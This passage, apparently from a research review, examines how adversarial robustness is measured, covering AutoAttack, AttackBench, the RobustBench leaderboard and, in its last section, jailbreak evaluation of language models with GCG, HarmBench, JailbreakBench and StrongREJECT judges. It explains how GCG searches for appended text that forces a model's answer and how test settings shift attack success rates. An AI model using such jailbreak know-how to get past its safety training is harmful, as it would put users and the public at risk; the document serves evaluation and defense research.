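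The sample was also limited to networks that Croce and Hein could obtain or rebuild. Several authors did not reply or could not provide a model or code. If authors with weak defenses were less willing to share them, the re-test understates the problem. These gaps also show that a common attack is of little use without public models to run it on.

AutoAttack can overestimate a network's robustness, as the paper's own results show. The claimed accuracy of the k-winners-take-all network was 52.4%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%. When Croce and Hein doubled Square Attack's queries to 10,000 and ran it from ten random starts, accuracy on a sample of 500 images fell to 8.0%. AutoAttack had therefore corrected most of the original overestimate but still left a sizeable one.

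In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) broke known attacks into reusable parts and had a program search for the best combination against each of 24 defenses. For ten of them, the search produced between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and for the rest it did about as well or slightly better. So AutoAttack was close to the best available attack on many defenses and far from it on some, and one cannot tell which from its score alone. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defenses with tailored attacks and found no single strategy that would have worked on all of them.

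Occasionally, a proof shows how close an attack's estimate is to a network's true robust accuracy. One MNIST network kept 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a verifier had certified at least 93.32%, so its robust accuracy lies between those two figures. For networks without such a proof, Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test, but say they do not consider it the ultimate attack.

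### Who tests the attack

*VanillaBench* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as widely accepted. A fault in the code of such a widely used attack would affect every score that depends on it, and researchers have found faults in popular attack code before. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) reports the same error in the PGD code of four of the most widely used libraries, CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and Torchattacks, and recommends re-testing every defense that relied on that code.

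Researchers can test an attack by giving it a problem with a known answer. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) modify a network slightly so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example. An attack that fails to find these examples is too weak. The original evaluations of eleven of thirteen published defenses failed this test, and stronger attacks that had broken those defenses passed it. A pass is less informative than a failure, since an attack may find the planted examples and still miss the ones in the unmodified network.

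Researchers can instead compare attacks with one another, which for image classifiers is simpler than comparing defenses. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on a classifier's true robust accuracy, so the attack that leaves the lowest accuracy gives the most accurate estimate. Later attacks have been compared with AutoAttack in this way. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022), for example, introduces one that chooses its starting points separately for each network.

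Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran the largest comparison of this kind, *AttackBench*. They tested 102 implementations of about 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six software libraries and the inventors' own code, on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. They report 815 experiments in total, but the ones they itemize add up to 650. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes separately, so a simple attack could take 1,000 steps.

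For each image they recorded the smallest change with which the attack fooled the network. From these sizes they drew a curve of the accuracy that remains as the size limit grows. A strong attack makes the curve fall quickly, so the area under it is small. They then pooled all the attacks, taking the smallest successful change for each image, and scored each attack against this pool:

optimality = (ρ × ε₀ − area for the attack) / (ρ × ε₀ − area for the pool)

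ρ is the network's accuracy without an attack, and ε₀ is the size limit at which the pool breaks every image. Suppose accuracy is 90% and ε₀ is 10, so ρ × ε₀ is 9. If the pool's area is 3 and one attack's area is 4.5, that attack's optimality is (9 − 4.5)/(9 − 3), or 75%. The final ranking uses each attack's average optimality over the networks. An attack with 100% would match the pool everywhere, but the pool is only the best that these attacks could do together, so the ranking won't reveal a weakness that all of them miss.

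The most important finding for benchmarks is how much implementations of the same attack differ. The table shows the largest gaps between APGD implementations. The ℓ₁ limit caps the sum of all changes to the image, and the ℓ₂ limit caps their Euclidean length. AdvLib is a software library by two of the AttackBench researchers.

| Dataset and limit | Stronger version | Weaker version | Difference in the code |
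|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₁ | Inventors' code, 90.9% | ART, about 26% | ART makes five random starts by default instead of one |
| ImageNet, ℓ₂ | AdvLib, 95.9% | Inventors' code, 36.2% | AdvLib uses DLR by default, the inventors' code uses cross-entropy |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | AdvLib, 97% | Inventors' code, 39.1% | Same as for ℓ₂ |

These gaps come from default settings, not broken code, and the size of the first depends on the rules of the comparison. Random starts normally make an attack stronger, but under a cap of 2,000 passes they use up the budget before the attack can try smaller changes. Without the cap, ART's version might have done much better. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a short summary of AttackBench, repeats the drop from 90.9% to 26% without mentioning that it applies only to the ℓ₁ limit. Under the ℓ∞ limit, which most CIFAR-10 results use,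 the inventors' code scored 97.5% and ART's version 77.5%, which is still a large difference.

Some versions hardly ran at all. On one CIFAR-10 network, the Torchattacks version of APGD made one forward pass per image and no backward pass, and it succeeded on 10.1% of the images. It can't have computed a gradient, so these were presumably images that the network mislabels anyway. The same version was among the best when Cinà and colleagues fed in images one at a time instead of in batches. A failure like this is more dangerous than a crash, because the tester gets a plausible number and may publish it as robustness. Their appendix gives the failed run an optimality of 61.7%, which is hard to reconcile with the formula, since an attack that finds nothing should score zero. The AttackBench scores are therefore better evidence of large differences than of small ones.

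Freezing one implementation prevents two groups from getting different scores just because they downloaded APGD from different libraries. AttackBench also partly supports the choice of components in AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit, the inventors' version of APGD that tries particular wrong labels scored highest of all attacks, at 97.6%. No attack reached 100%, which is a reason to combine several.

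But a benchmark that fixes a weak version of an attack gives every entry the same weak test. This happened with DeepSec, a 2019 platform that ran 16 attacks against 13 defenses and, according to Cinà and colleagues, was heavily criticized for flaws in its implementation. An equal shortfall on every defense would leave the ranking unchanged, but in AttackBench the shortfall depends on the network. Under the ℓ∞ limit, the inventors' version of FAB reached 98.1% optimality on one CIFAR-10 network and 0.8% on the k-winners-take-all network, where Croce and Hein had also seen it fail. Even with two good versions of APGD, which one did better depended on the network. The inventors' version scored 97.8% to AdvLib's 90.8% on one network, but 93.2% to AdvLib's 95.8% on another. A leaderboard that used only one of these versions could favour a defense because of a default setting that a programmer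 chose.

Correcting a frozen attack later also has a drawback, because new scores may no longer be comparable with old ones. According to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the library's maintainers treat any bug fix that changes benchmark results as a new major version, and they tell researchers to compare only results from the same major version. Benchmark organizers can keep a known fault so that old and new scores remain comparable, or fix it and rerun every old entry. Fixing it is clearly better if the models are public and the attack takes little compute, and both conditions are easier to meet for small image classifiers than for large models.

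Researchers also change the standard test to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes an evaluation that uses a quarter of the test images and omits the FAB attack, on the grounds that it was ineffective against the models being tested. The resulting scores are about half a point higher than those on the public leaderboard. The models in the paper can still be compared fairly with one another because they were all tested the same way, but their scores can't be compared fairly with the leaderboard's. Half a point is most of the gap between the top two entries in the early CIFAR-10 ranking.

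## Evidence from the image-robustness leaderboard since 2020

Croce and colleagues launched the RobustBench leaderboard in 2020, and it has applied the same test to image classifiers for about six years. Its history is the best available record of what happened after a field adopted a shared test. However, the record has no control group, because no comparable field worked on the same problem without a leaderboard.

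### Two earlier attempts

RobustML had relied on volunteers to attack published defenses, and too few did. RobustBench's maintainers praise adaptive attacks on their website but argue that these attacks take a lot of time and can't be standardized. They therefore run one fixed attack on every entry and add adaptive results when somebody supplies them. They also set no deadline, unlike two contests at the NeurIPS conference in 2017 and 2018, which could only identify the best defenses at the time.

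DeepSec's developers did not depend on volunteers, but Carlini (2019) found in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* that they had tested the defenses badly. They generated the attacked images on an undefended model and reused them on the defended ones, so a defense could do well just by differing from that model. Carlini compares this to testing one cipher with the exact technique that breaks another.

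The developers also averaged the results over attacks. If a defense withstands nine weak attacks and always fails against a tenth, its average is 90%, but a real attacker would use the tenth. On CIFAR-10, a defense called NAT had the highest average, although other researchers' attacks had already shown it to be less robust than the defense by Madry and colleagues. Some averages also combined different threat models. A robustness of 60% then means that an attacker who picks a threat model at random, and then an attack at random, fails 60% of the time, but as Carlini points out, no attacker would choose this way.

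The code also had mistakes. The developers reported that a simple one-step attack succeeded on 30.4% of MNIST images, but Carlini's version of the same attack reached 66% on their model. When the developers rebuilt the defense by Madry and colleagues, they used too small a network and trained it for 20 passes through the data instead of 83, then concluded that a weaker form of training worked better. Some of their tests let the attacker change each pixel by more than half its full range, which is enough to turn any picture solid grey.

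Carlini called such experiments "worse than experiments not performed when published as authoritative results". He also criticized the developers for writing their own attack code when the CleverHans library already had correct versions, though other researchers later found an error in that library's PGD code as well.

### The rules of the leaderboard

Croce and colleagues avoid most of these faults. They run AutoAttack, a set of attacks, on each submitted model, and count the model as robust on an image only if it classifies the image correctly under every attack. They use the threat model that the defense was trained for. They restrict which models may enter because AutoAttack is unreliable on some kinds of defense.

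| Excluded kind of model | Why AutoAttack is unreliable on it |
|---|---|
| Models whose gradients are zero, for instance because they round the pixel values first | Small changes have no effect until a value crosses a rounding threshold, so the gradient doesn't tell the attacker where to go |
| Models that make random choices | The gradient varies from run to run, and the model may label the same image differently each time |
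| Models that solve an optimization problem for every input | Computing a gradient through the whole procedure is difficult or extremely expensive |

Researchers can attack all three kinds, but they usually have to design the attack for the particular defense. Croce and colleagues chose to cover fewer defenses so that the test would be reliable. They admit that this choice may bias the leaderboard, and they promise to lift a restriction once someone finds a standard test that works without it.

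Entrants must also have a public paper and share their trained model with the maintainers, who then run AutoAttack themselves. If entrants don't share the model, the maintainers can list the entry temporarily as "unverified" and may later remove it. With the entrants' permission, the maintainers put many of the models in a public collection, the Model Zoo, which had more than 80 by 2021. Anyone who invents a new attack can download these models and test the attack on all of them.

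The leaderboard lists each entry's robust accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest robust accuracy under any attack so far, including attacks that outsiders submit. Entries are ranked by the lowest accuracy, so an adaptive attack can move an entry down even if AutoAttack did not find the problem.

### When the standard test fails

Square Attack is the only one of AutoAttack's four attacks that uses just the model's output scores. An attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one who sees only the scores. If Square Attack breaks many images that the other three could not, something is probably wrong with the gradients those three use. AutoAttack therefore prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, and the maintainers flag the entry.

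The rule came from the case of the k-winners-take-all network. AutoAttack had reduced the network's accuracy from the claimed 52.4% to 18.50%, and Square Attack accounted for more than ten points of the drop. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. Extra starts help because the attack is a random search. If one run had a 5% chance of breaking a certain image, 30 independent runs would have a 79% chance. The original claim was at least 45 points too high, and AutoAttack had found about three quarters of that error. The maintainers could use the warning to decide where to look for the rest.

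Carlini preserved a copy of the whole CIFAR-10 leaderboard from early 2024 by using it as a test question for language models. Two of its 94 defenses are flagged because AutoAttack gave a warning, and for another 31 the leaderboard does not say whether it did. The second flagged defense adds a component called a neural ODE to an earlier network by Rebuffi and colleagues. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.28%, the highest on the leaderboard. Image changes computed to fool the earlier network lowered that to 64.20%, which placed the defense twelfth and below the earlier network's own 66.56%.

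A newer case is *MeanSparse* (2024), which describes an operation that researchers can add to a finished network. The operation replaces small deviations of an internal value from its average with the average itself. The paper cites the RobustBench rankings as evidence that this raises the best robust accuracy. Adding the operation to the leading network raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. But the operation is flat around the average, so gradients vanish there. An attack that computes gradients using a smooth substitute for the operation lowered the score to 73.10%, and in April 2026 RobustBench ranked the modified network second, behind the original. RobustBench shows the same pattern on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, where the operation appeared to raise a network's accuracy from 42.67% to 44.78%, but the tailored attack lowered it to 42.25%.

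This means that the apparent gain of 1.57 points is no evidence of an improvement. It doesn't prove that the operation makes networks less robust, because the original networks did not face an attack designed for them. Readers who look only at the AutoAttack column can still take the gain as evidence. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* called the modified network the most robust, at 75.28%. A month earlier, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* had ranked the original first.

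The second column depends on people to supply stronger attacks, and few have. In the early-2024 copy, 80 of the 94 defenses have the same number in both columns. Of the other 14, 12 have a lower second number because their own authors had tested them harder. The columns don't record outside attacks that failed to beat AutoAttack, so there may have been more attempts. Still, the shortage of volunteers that hurt RobustML seems to have persisted. For 11 of the 12 defenses that their own authors had tested harder, the extra testing lowered the score by no more than 0.13 points. This suggests that AutoAttack is accurate on ordinary adversarially trained networks, or at least that a somewhat stronger attack of the same kind lowers scores little further.

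### Where the gains came from

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best score rose from 44.04% for the 2018 network by Madry and colleagues to 73.71% for a network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Groups led by Carmon, Gowal, Rebuffi, Wang and Peng made the main advances in between. All used versions of the WideResNet, a standard image network.

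| Date | Group | Best known robust accuracy | Network | Additional training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Madry | 44.04% | WideResNet-34-10 | None |
| 2019 | Carmon | 59.53% | WideResNet-28-10 | Unlabelled images |
| October 2020 | Gowal | 65.87% | WideResNet-70-16 | Extra data |
| March 2021 | Rebuffi | 66.56% | WideResNet-70-16 | Extra data |
| 2023 | Wang | 70.69% | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic |
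| 2023 | Peng | 71.07% | Modified WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 | Bartoldson | 73.71% | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic |

They also all used adversarial training, in which the training program attacks the current network at each step and then adjusts it to label the attacked images correctly. The later groups changed the loss, the amount of data, the size of the network and many details of the procedure.

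Most record entries changed several of these things at once, so the table doesn't show which change mattered. Other entries in the early-2024 copy allow rough comparisons in which most things stayed the same:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method, 2018 to 2022 | WideResNet-34-10, no additional images | 44.04% | 58.04% |
| Extra data | Gowal's method, WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14% | 65.87% |
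| Network size, from 28-10 to 70-16 | Gowal's method with extra data | 62.76% | 65.87% |
| Network design | 50 million synthetic images, same nominal size | 70.69% | 71.07% |

Better training alone added about 14 points, nearly half of the total rise. Extra data added almost nine, and a much larger network added about three. These effects can't simply be summed, because a large network may benefit more from extra data than a small one, and papers differ in details that the leaderboard doesn't record.

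After March 2021, the record did not rise again until 2023. The 2023 gain came largely from better synthetic data. Wang and colleagues used an improved diffusion model, a program that learns to generate images, to make 50 million new training images. Peng and colleagues then redesigned the network and gained only 0.38 points.

### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether the remaining errors were just due to a lack of scale. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the results, including this one, adapted from research on language models:

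L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The researchers estimate the constants A, B, E, α and β. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

According to the formulas, the network by Wang and colleagues, which held the record until Peng's redesign, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A smaller network trained on more images should do better with the same amount of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this with a network of 79 million parameters, compared with 267 million in Wang's. It reached 71.59%, almost a point above Wang's network and about half a point above Peng's. The 73.71% record required more computation, with over 10²¹ arithmetic operations for training.

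The formulas also predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited synthetic images of perfect quality. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics chips that AI companies were using in 2024. This estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates to about a billion times the computation of the largest training run. Still, scaling alone would be impractical unless the estimate were too high by a huge factor.

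To find out why accuracy might level off, Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members and GPT-4 label the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images on which their best network failed under AutoAttack. Assuming people would label all the other images correctly, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly or one person did so with high confidence, which left 727 invalid images. Some of these showed no clearly recognizable object, while the attack had made others look like a different class, such as a horse that resembled another animal.

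A change of 8/255 can sometimes alter an image's correct label, contrary to the threat model's assumption. A network that classified these invalid images as people do would lose points. Excluding them raises the best network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The human estimate is weak evidence for an exact ceiling because it comes from three people who all worked on the project. Removing the invalid images from the benchmark would be awkward because the attack computes new changes for each network, so an image that becomes invalid in one test may stay valid in another.

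Two later papers claim higher scores than the 73.71% at the top of the April 2026 leaderboard. In one of them, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) report 74.97% under AutoAttack for a vision transformer, a network design that had done poorly on small datasets. They used Wang's synthetic images. Their smaller transformer reached 71.31% after 2,000 passes through the data, and most of the further gain came from a larger network and 10,000 passes. The leaderboard's maintainers had apparently not confirmed the 74.97%, since it would have ranked first.

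The other paper, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), reports 76.63% for a network that makes random choices and needs no adversarial training. The best earlier result it gives for a defense of this kind is 71.29%. The leaderboard's rules exclude randomized networks, and Croce and Hein had found that published claims for randomized defenses were often far too high. The attack used here was a version of AutoAttack that averages over 20 random runs. Until someone attacks this network with a method designed for it, 76.63% is hard to compare with the leaderboard's scores.

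### Whether the leaderboard caused the progress

The record is cumulative in that later groups kept the parts of earlier methods that worked. Bartoldson and colleagues followed the training procedure of Wang and colleagues, as did Wu and colleagues. That procedure used a loss that Zhang and colleagues published in 2019 and the kind of adversarial training that Madry and colleagues introduced. Accuracy on unmodified images also rose, from 87.14% for the 2018 network to 93.68% for the top network in 2026, so robustness improved without a loss of ordinary accuracy.

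But much of the rise came before the leaderboard existed. Researchers later ran AutoAttack on the older networks and found that the best score had risen by 15.5 points between 2018 and 2019. It had gained another 6.3 by October 2020, when both RobustBench and the paper by Gowal and colleagues appeared, and it has risen by only 7.8 since. The early gains show that the field could make large advances without a leaderboard, but the slower pace since then doesn't show that the leaderboard was useless, because later points are probably harder to gain, especially if the ceiling is near 90%.

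Some of the later gains also had causes outside the field. Researchers developed diffusion models to generate images, and the computing power for longer training runs would have become available anyway. Someone would probably have tried synthetic data in adversarial training even without a public ranking.

The stronger argument for the leaderboard is that it helped researchers choose which methods to build on. When Croce and Hein re-tested CIFAR-10 defenses with AutoAttack, only one of the five with the highest published claims was among the best. By contrast, the method that led the leaderboard in early 2023 was sound enough for two other groups to improve on it. Croce and colleagues also list papers that used RobustBench to identify the state of the art or used its models to test new attacks.

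Even this effect may be due to AutoAttack more than to the ranking. AutoAttack appeared a few months before RobustBench, and authors could have run it on their own models and published the results without a leaderboard. RobustBench added independent checks, a common collection of models and a place to record stronger attacks. That record was useful in the neural ODE and MeanSparse cases, because AutoAttack alone would have ranked both defenses first. We can't separate these contributions using the historical record, because nearly everyone adopted them at about the same time.

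The leaderboard's influence may also be fading. Its CIFAR-10 list had 94 entries in early 2024, and the version that *VanillaBench* used in 2026 has 98, none published after 2024. If new results appear only in papers, comparisons become less reliable again, even if every author runs AutoAttack.

### Criticisms and replies

One objection is that a leaderboard steers researchers towards the defenses it can test. All the record holders used adversarial training and some form of WideResNet. Bartoldson and colleagues say they chose WideResNet partly because it was widely used for the problem. Wu and colleagues argue that it had become the standard against which people measured robustness, and that a different design could beat it. Some of the defenses the leaderboard excludes may also be good ideas that nobody pursues because they can't be ranked.

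Croce and colleagues reply that noncertified defenses of the excluded kinds often only make gradient-based attacks harder, without improving robustness much. They knew of no competitive defense that relied solely on zero gradients. They are less dismissive of randomness, which can improve robustness and helps with certification, so excluding it could do more harm. The rules also failed to keep out MeanSparse, a defense whose robustness AutoAttack overestimated. On balance, the restrictions seem reasonable for a ranking, as long as people don't treat a defense's absence from it as evidence against the defense.

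The threat model is also narrow. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small pixel changes necessary but not sufficient, and they maintain separate rankings for another limit on the size of changes and for common corruptions such as blur and noise. They also found that CIFAR-10 networks with higher robust accuracy tended to be more accurate on images from somewhat different sources, which suggests that the scores measure something beyond resistance to one artificial attack. But they state that a good score does not guarantee safety in deployment, because real threats may be quite different. An average score can also hide poor performance on particular classes, and many of the networks had much lower robust accuracy on pictures of deer than on other classes.

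*VanillaBench* adds that the rankings make it hard to see how much accuracy on unmodified images is lost in exchange for robustness, which matters when choosing a classifier for practical use. The 98 CIFAR-10 networks label 87.49% of unmodified images correctly on average, while the best ordinary network reaches 99.50%. Part of this 12-point gap comes from differences in network design, and it shrinks to 7.6 points when the comparison is with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The leaderboard does show accuracy on unmodified images, and the early-2024 copy includes one ordinary network for comparison, but that network's 94.78% is well below the best that ordinary training can achieve.

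Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, make a more unusual objection. They argue that the standard attack is unrealistically strong, because its changes are so large that a simple detector can spot them. Their detector breaks each image down into coarse and fine patterns with a Fourier transform and learns which combinations are typical of attacked images. They multiply an attack's success rate by the share of attacked images that the detector misses:

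success under detection = success rate × miss rate

On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack succeeded on every image, but one version of the detector caught all of the attacked images in the sample. DeepFool, an older attack that looks for the smallest harmful change, also succeeded on every image, and the detector missed 53% of its images. An attacker who needs to avoid detection would do better with DeepFool. Lorenz and colleagues also tried smaller size limits for AutoAttack and still considered the attack's changes too conspicuous. They worry that such a strong test could hold back defenses useful in practice.

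The experiment has two weaknesses as a criticism of the leaderboard. First, Lorenz and colleagues used a network without robust training, which tiny changes to an image can fool. Networks on the leaderboard usually require larger changes, which might make DeepFool's images easier to detect too. Second, nobody adapted AutoAttack to the detector. AutoAttack isn't designed to make its changes inconspicuous, but an attacker who knew about the detector could try to fool both it and the network. The result shows that a detector can stop an attack that wasn't designed to evade it, and this kind of evidence has misled researchers about many other defenses.

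Lorenz and colleagues are more convincing when they warn against generalizing from CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. In their tests, AutoAttack became easier to detect on larger images, while DeepFool did not. Model rankings also differed between datasets. Wu and colleagues note that WideResNets dominated the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards, while transformers led the leaderboard for ImageNet, which has far more images and larger ones. A researcher who relied on CIFAR-10 alone would have picked the wrong design for ImageNet. Their results suggest that the amount of training data partly explains the difference, since transformers also did well on CIFAR-10 when trained with 50 million synthetic images.

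## Evidence from differences between language-model test pipelines

Researchers who test image classifiers mostly use the same images and count successes the same way, so when Croce and Hein re-tested published defenses, the scores changed mainly because the attack did. Tests of language models can differ at every step from the request to the final score. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested a dozen jailbreaks from earlier work and could not reproduce some of the published success rates. They attribute this to differences in test settings and in the definition of success, and to newer models.

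In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) measured at each stage of the pipeline how much an attack success rate (ASR) changes when the defense stays the same. If it changes by as much as the usual gap between two defenses, researchers can't rank defenses by comparing ASRs from different papers.

### Requests and sampling error

The common test sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful requests, and many researchers use only part of one. Beyer and colleagues list papers that tested on 40, 50, 100 or 159 requests, and note that researchers often explain their selection poorly or not at all. Researchers use so few requests mainly because running attacks takes a lot of compute. GCG, a widely used attack that searches for text to add to a request, needs about 256,000 forward passes through the model per request at its default settings.

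Small samples make it hard to tell two defenses apart. Suppose an attack succeeds on 40 of 100 requests against defense A and on 50 of 100 different requests against defense B. If the two samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.4 × 0.6/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.07

or 7 percentage points. The gap of 10 points is only about 1.4 standard errors, and two equally good defenses would differ by at least that much about 15% of the time. To reach the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, researchers would need about 190 requests per defense for a 10-point gap and about 760 for a five-point gap.

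Testing both defenses on the same requests helps because some requests are much easier for an attacker than others. With separate samples, one defense may get more of the easy ones by chance. With shared requests, the results might look like this:

| | Attack succeeds against B | Attack fails against B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds against A | 38 | 2 |
| Attack fails against A | 12 | 48 |

The rates are still 40% and 50%, but 86 requests had the same outcome for both defenses, so the difference depends only on the other 14. Its standard error is now √(14/100² − 10²/100³), or about 3.6 points, and the gap is 2.8 standard errors. Testing both defenses on the same requests would not help if their failures were unrelated, because about 50 requests would have different outcomes and the standard error would be 7 points again.

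A standard list of requests lets later groups make this paired comparison without re-running the older defense, as long as the earlier group published its result for each request. A group that picks its own subset loses much of that advantage. Beyer and colleagues suggest that every new dataset include a small fixed subset for development, and that researchers use the full set for their main claims. They also calculate that key results in a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues, from a leading AI company, would have been inconclusive on public datasets alone.

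Adding requests to a test doesn't help if they are badly chosen. AdvBench, a popular set of test requests, includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries, so a model may answer them because its developer allows it to. Many of the requests also have nearly the same structure, and we probably learn less from 100 similar requests than from 100 varied ones.

### From the request to the answer

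Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on one open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and varied the technical settings. They counted an attack on a request as successful if any prompt GCG tried during its search worked.

| Setting | ASR |
|---|---|
| Reference: Meta's chat template, strict filter, 16-bit parameters | 77% |
| Chat template from the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
| Filter from nanoGCG, a widely used version of the attack | 78% |
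| Filter that allows non-ASCII characters | 73% |
| 8-bit parameters | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

A chat template is the fixed text and markers that software puts around a user's message to identify the speaker to the model. The system message holds the developer's standing instructions. The filter removes candidate prompts that a user could not send. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 saves memory.

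A careful researcher might use any of these six setups. Even without the last row, two groups could report 71% and 85% for the same model under the same attack without either making an obvious mistake. This 14-point difference is larger than the gap between the two defenses in the sampling example, and testing more requests would not reduce it. Leaving out the system message lowered the ASR by 30 points, which a reader could easily mistake for the effect of a good defense.

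Actual mistakes are hard to notice because the program still runs normally. Language models read and write tokens, which are words, pieces of words or sometimes just spaces. The GCG attack pushes the model to start its answer with particular words. If the programmer overlooks a space that the model normally writes first, the attack must needlessly suppress it. Beyer and colleagues found that this error can lower GCG's success rate on an older Llama model by 28%, which makes the model look safer than it is.

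Implementation mistakes can also make a jailbreak attack look too strong. GCG can find token sequences that no typed text would produce, because the tokenizer would split the text differently. *AdversariaLLM* checks the whole conversation for this problem instead of only the added text. In 3,000 runs of GCG with 750,000 candidate prompts, its filter rejected 2% more candidates than existing filters, and 94% of the runs contained at least one of these additional candidates.

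The length of the answer also matters. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that the number of tokens the model may write can change the ASR by up to 30% when a simple text-matching program does the scoring. For example, a model may start to comply and then refuse, and a tester who cuts the answer short misses the refusal. *HarmBench* sets the limit at 512 tokens. Beyer and colleagues prefer to let the model finish, as it would for a real user, and report that there is still no common standard.

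Most jailbreak tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt should always get the same answer. But chatbots usually choose tokens with some randomness, so a model that refuses under greedy decoding may still comply some of the time in practice. Even greedy answers aren't fully repeatable. Testers often process several prompts at once to save time. *AdversariaLLM* reports that when a Llama model was run this way with standard software, only 19% of its answers matched those it gave when the same prompts were processed one at a time. Corrected code raised this to 71%. Some chat templates also insert the current date, so a test may change from one day to the next.

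### What counts as a success

After the model has answered, a judge has to decide whether the attack worked, and judges apply quite different standards.

| Judge | What counts as a success |
|---|---|
| Phrase matching, in early papers | The answer contains no standard refusal phrase |
| HarmBench | The model did what the user asked or clearly tried to |
| JailbreakBench | Another language model labels the answer unsafe |
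| StrongREJECT | A graded score for whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer is |
| MLCommons v1.0 | The answer treats the harmful act as acceptable or gives usable help with it |

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) found that earlier evaluation methods greatly overstated jailbreak success compared with human judgment. Jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make the model less capable, so it may agree to help and then write something vague or wrong. A judge that only checks for refusals counts this as a success. The StrongREJECT scorer instead measures how much useful information the answer contains.

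Mazeika and colleagues made the opposite choice. If a user asks for malware and the model writes code that doesn't work, HarmBench may still count the attack as a success, because they wanted to measure a model's safeguards separately from its skill. Both choices are reasonable, but HarmBench measures whether the model complied, while StrongREJECT measures whether the user got anything useful. An attack that makes models comply but give useless answers would score high on HarmBench and low on StrongREJECT.

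Beyer and colleagues had the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges score the same 5.27 million answers. The success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks. The disagreement also varied by up to 24% between models, even though the four models compared were all versions of the same Mistral model. Having everyone use the same judge therefore does not guarantee a fair ranking. Beyer and colleagues mention that judges raise more false alarms on models defended with circuit breakers than on ordinary models, so the defense looks worse than it is unless someone checks the answers by hand.

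An attack that makes many attempts also gives the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, an attack that never works still has a 63% chance of at least one apparent success in 100 attempts at the same request (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Beyer and colleagues want researchers to report multi-attempt attacks separately from those that test a single finished prompt. They also recommend using several common judges and checking about 100 answers by hand for every new attack or defense.

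*AdversariaLLM*, released in November 2025, makes the first of these recommendations easier to follow. Its companion package, JudgeZoo, contains 13 judges from earlier work and warns users when their settings differ from the original ones. Researchers can use it to check whether their conclusion depends on the judge. If it does, they still need human labels to find out which judge is more accurate.

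### What HarmBench and JailbreakBench standardized

Mazeika and colleagues surveyed earlier papers on automated attacks and found at least nine different ways of testing and little overlap in the attacks they compared. Their benchmark, HarmBench, replaced these with one set of 510 harmful requests, 110 of which include an image. It sets aside 100 of the 510 for development and forbids tuning on the rest. It also fixes the length of the answers, the decoding method and the judge. The researchers first tested candidate judges on unusual answers, such as refusals followed by compliance and harmless text on another subject, and many earlier judges did poorly.

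They then ran 18 attacks on 33 models and defenses. No attack worked well on every model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one. Contrary to earlier findings, larger models were no more robust than smaller ones of the same family. These conclusions would have been hard to reach by combining papers that tested different attacks in different ways.

JailbreakBench, also from 2024, is smaller, and several of its developers had worked on RobustBench. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a thesis by one of JailbreakBench's developers (Robey, 2024), describes 100 harmful requests in ten categories and a judge based on the open model Llama-3-70B. According to Maple and colleagues, the benchmark also standardizes the threat models and requires people who submit attacks to publish their prompts. Robey compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 pairs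 of requests and answers. This is a sensible check, but the sample is small, and the results may not carry over to attacks and defenses that change how models write.

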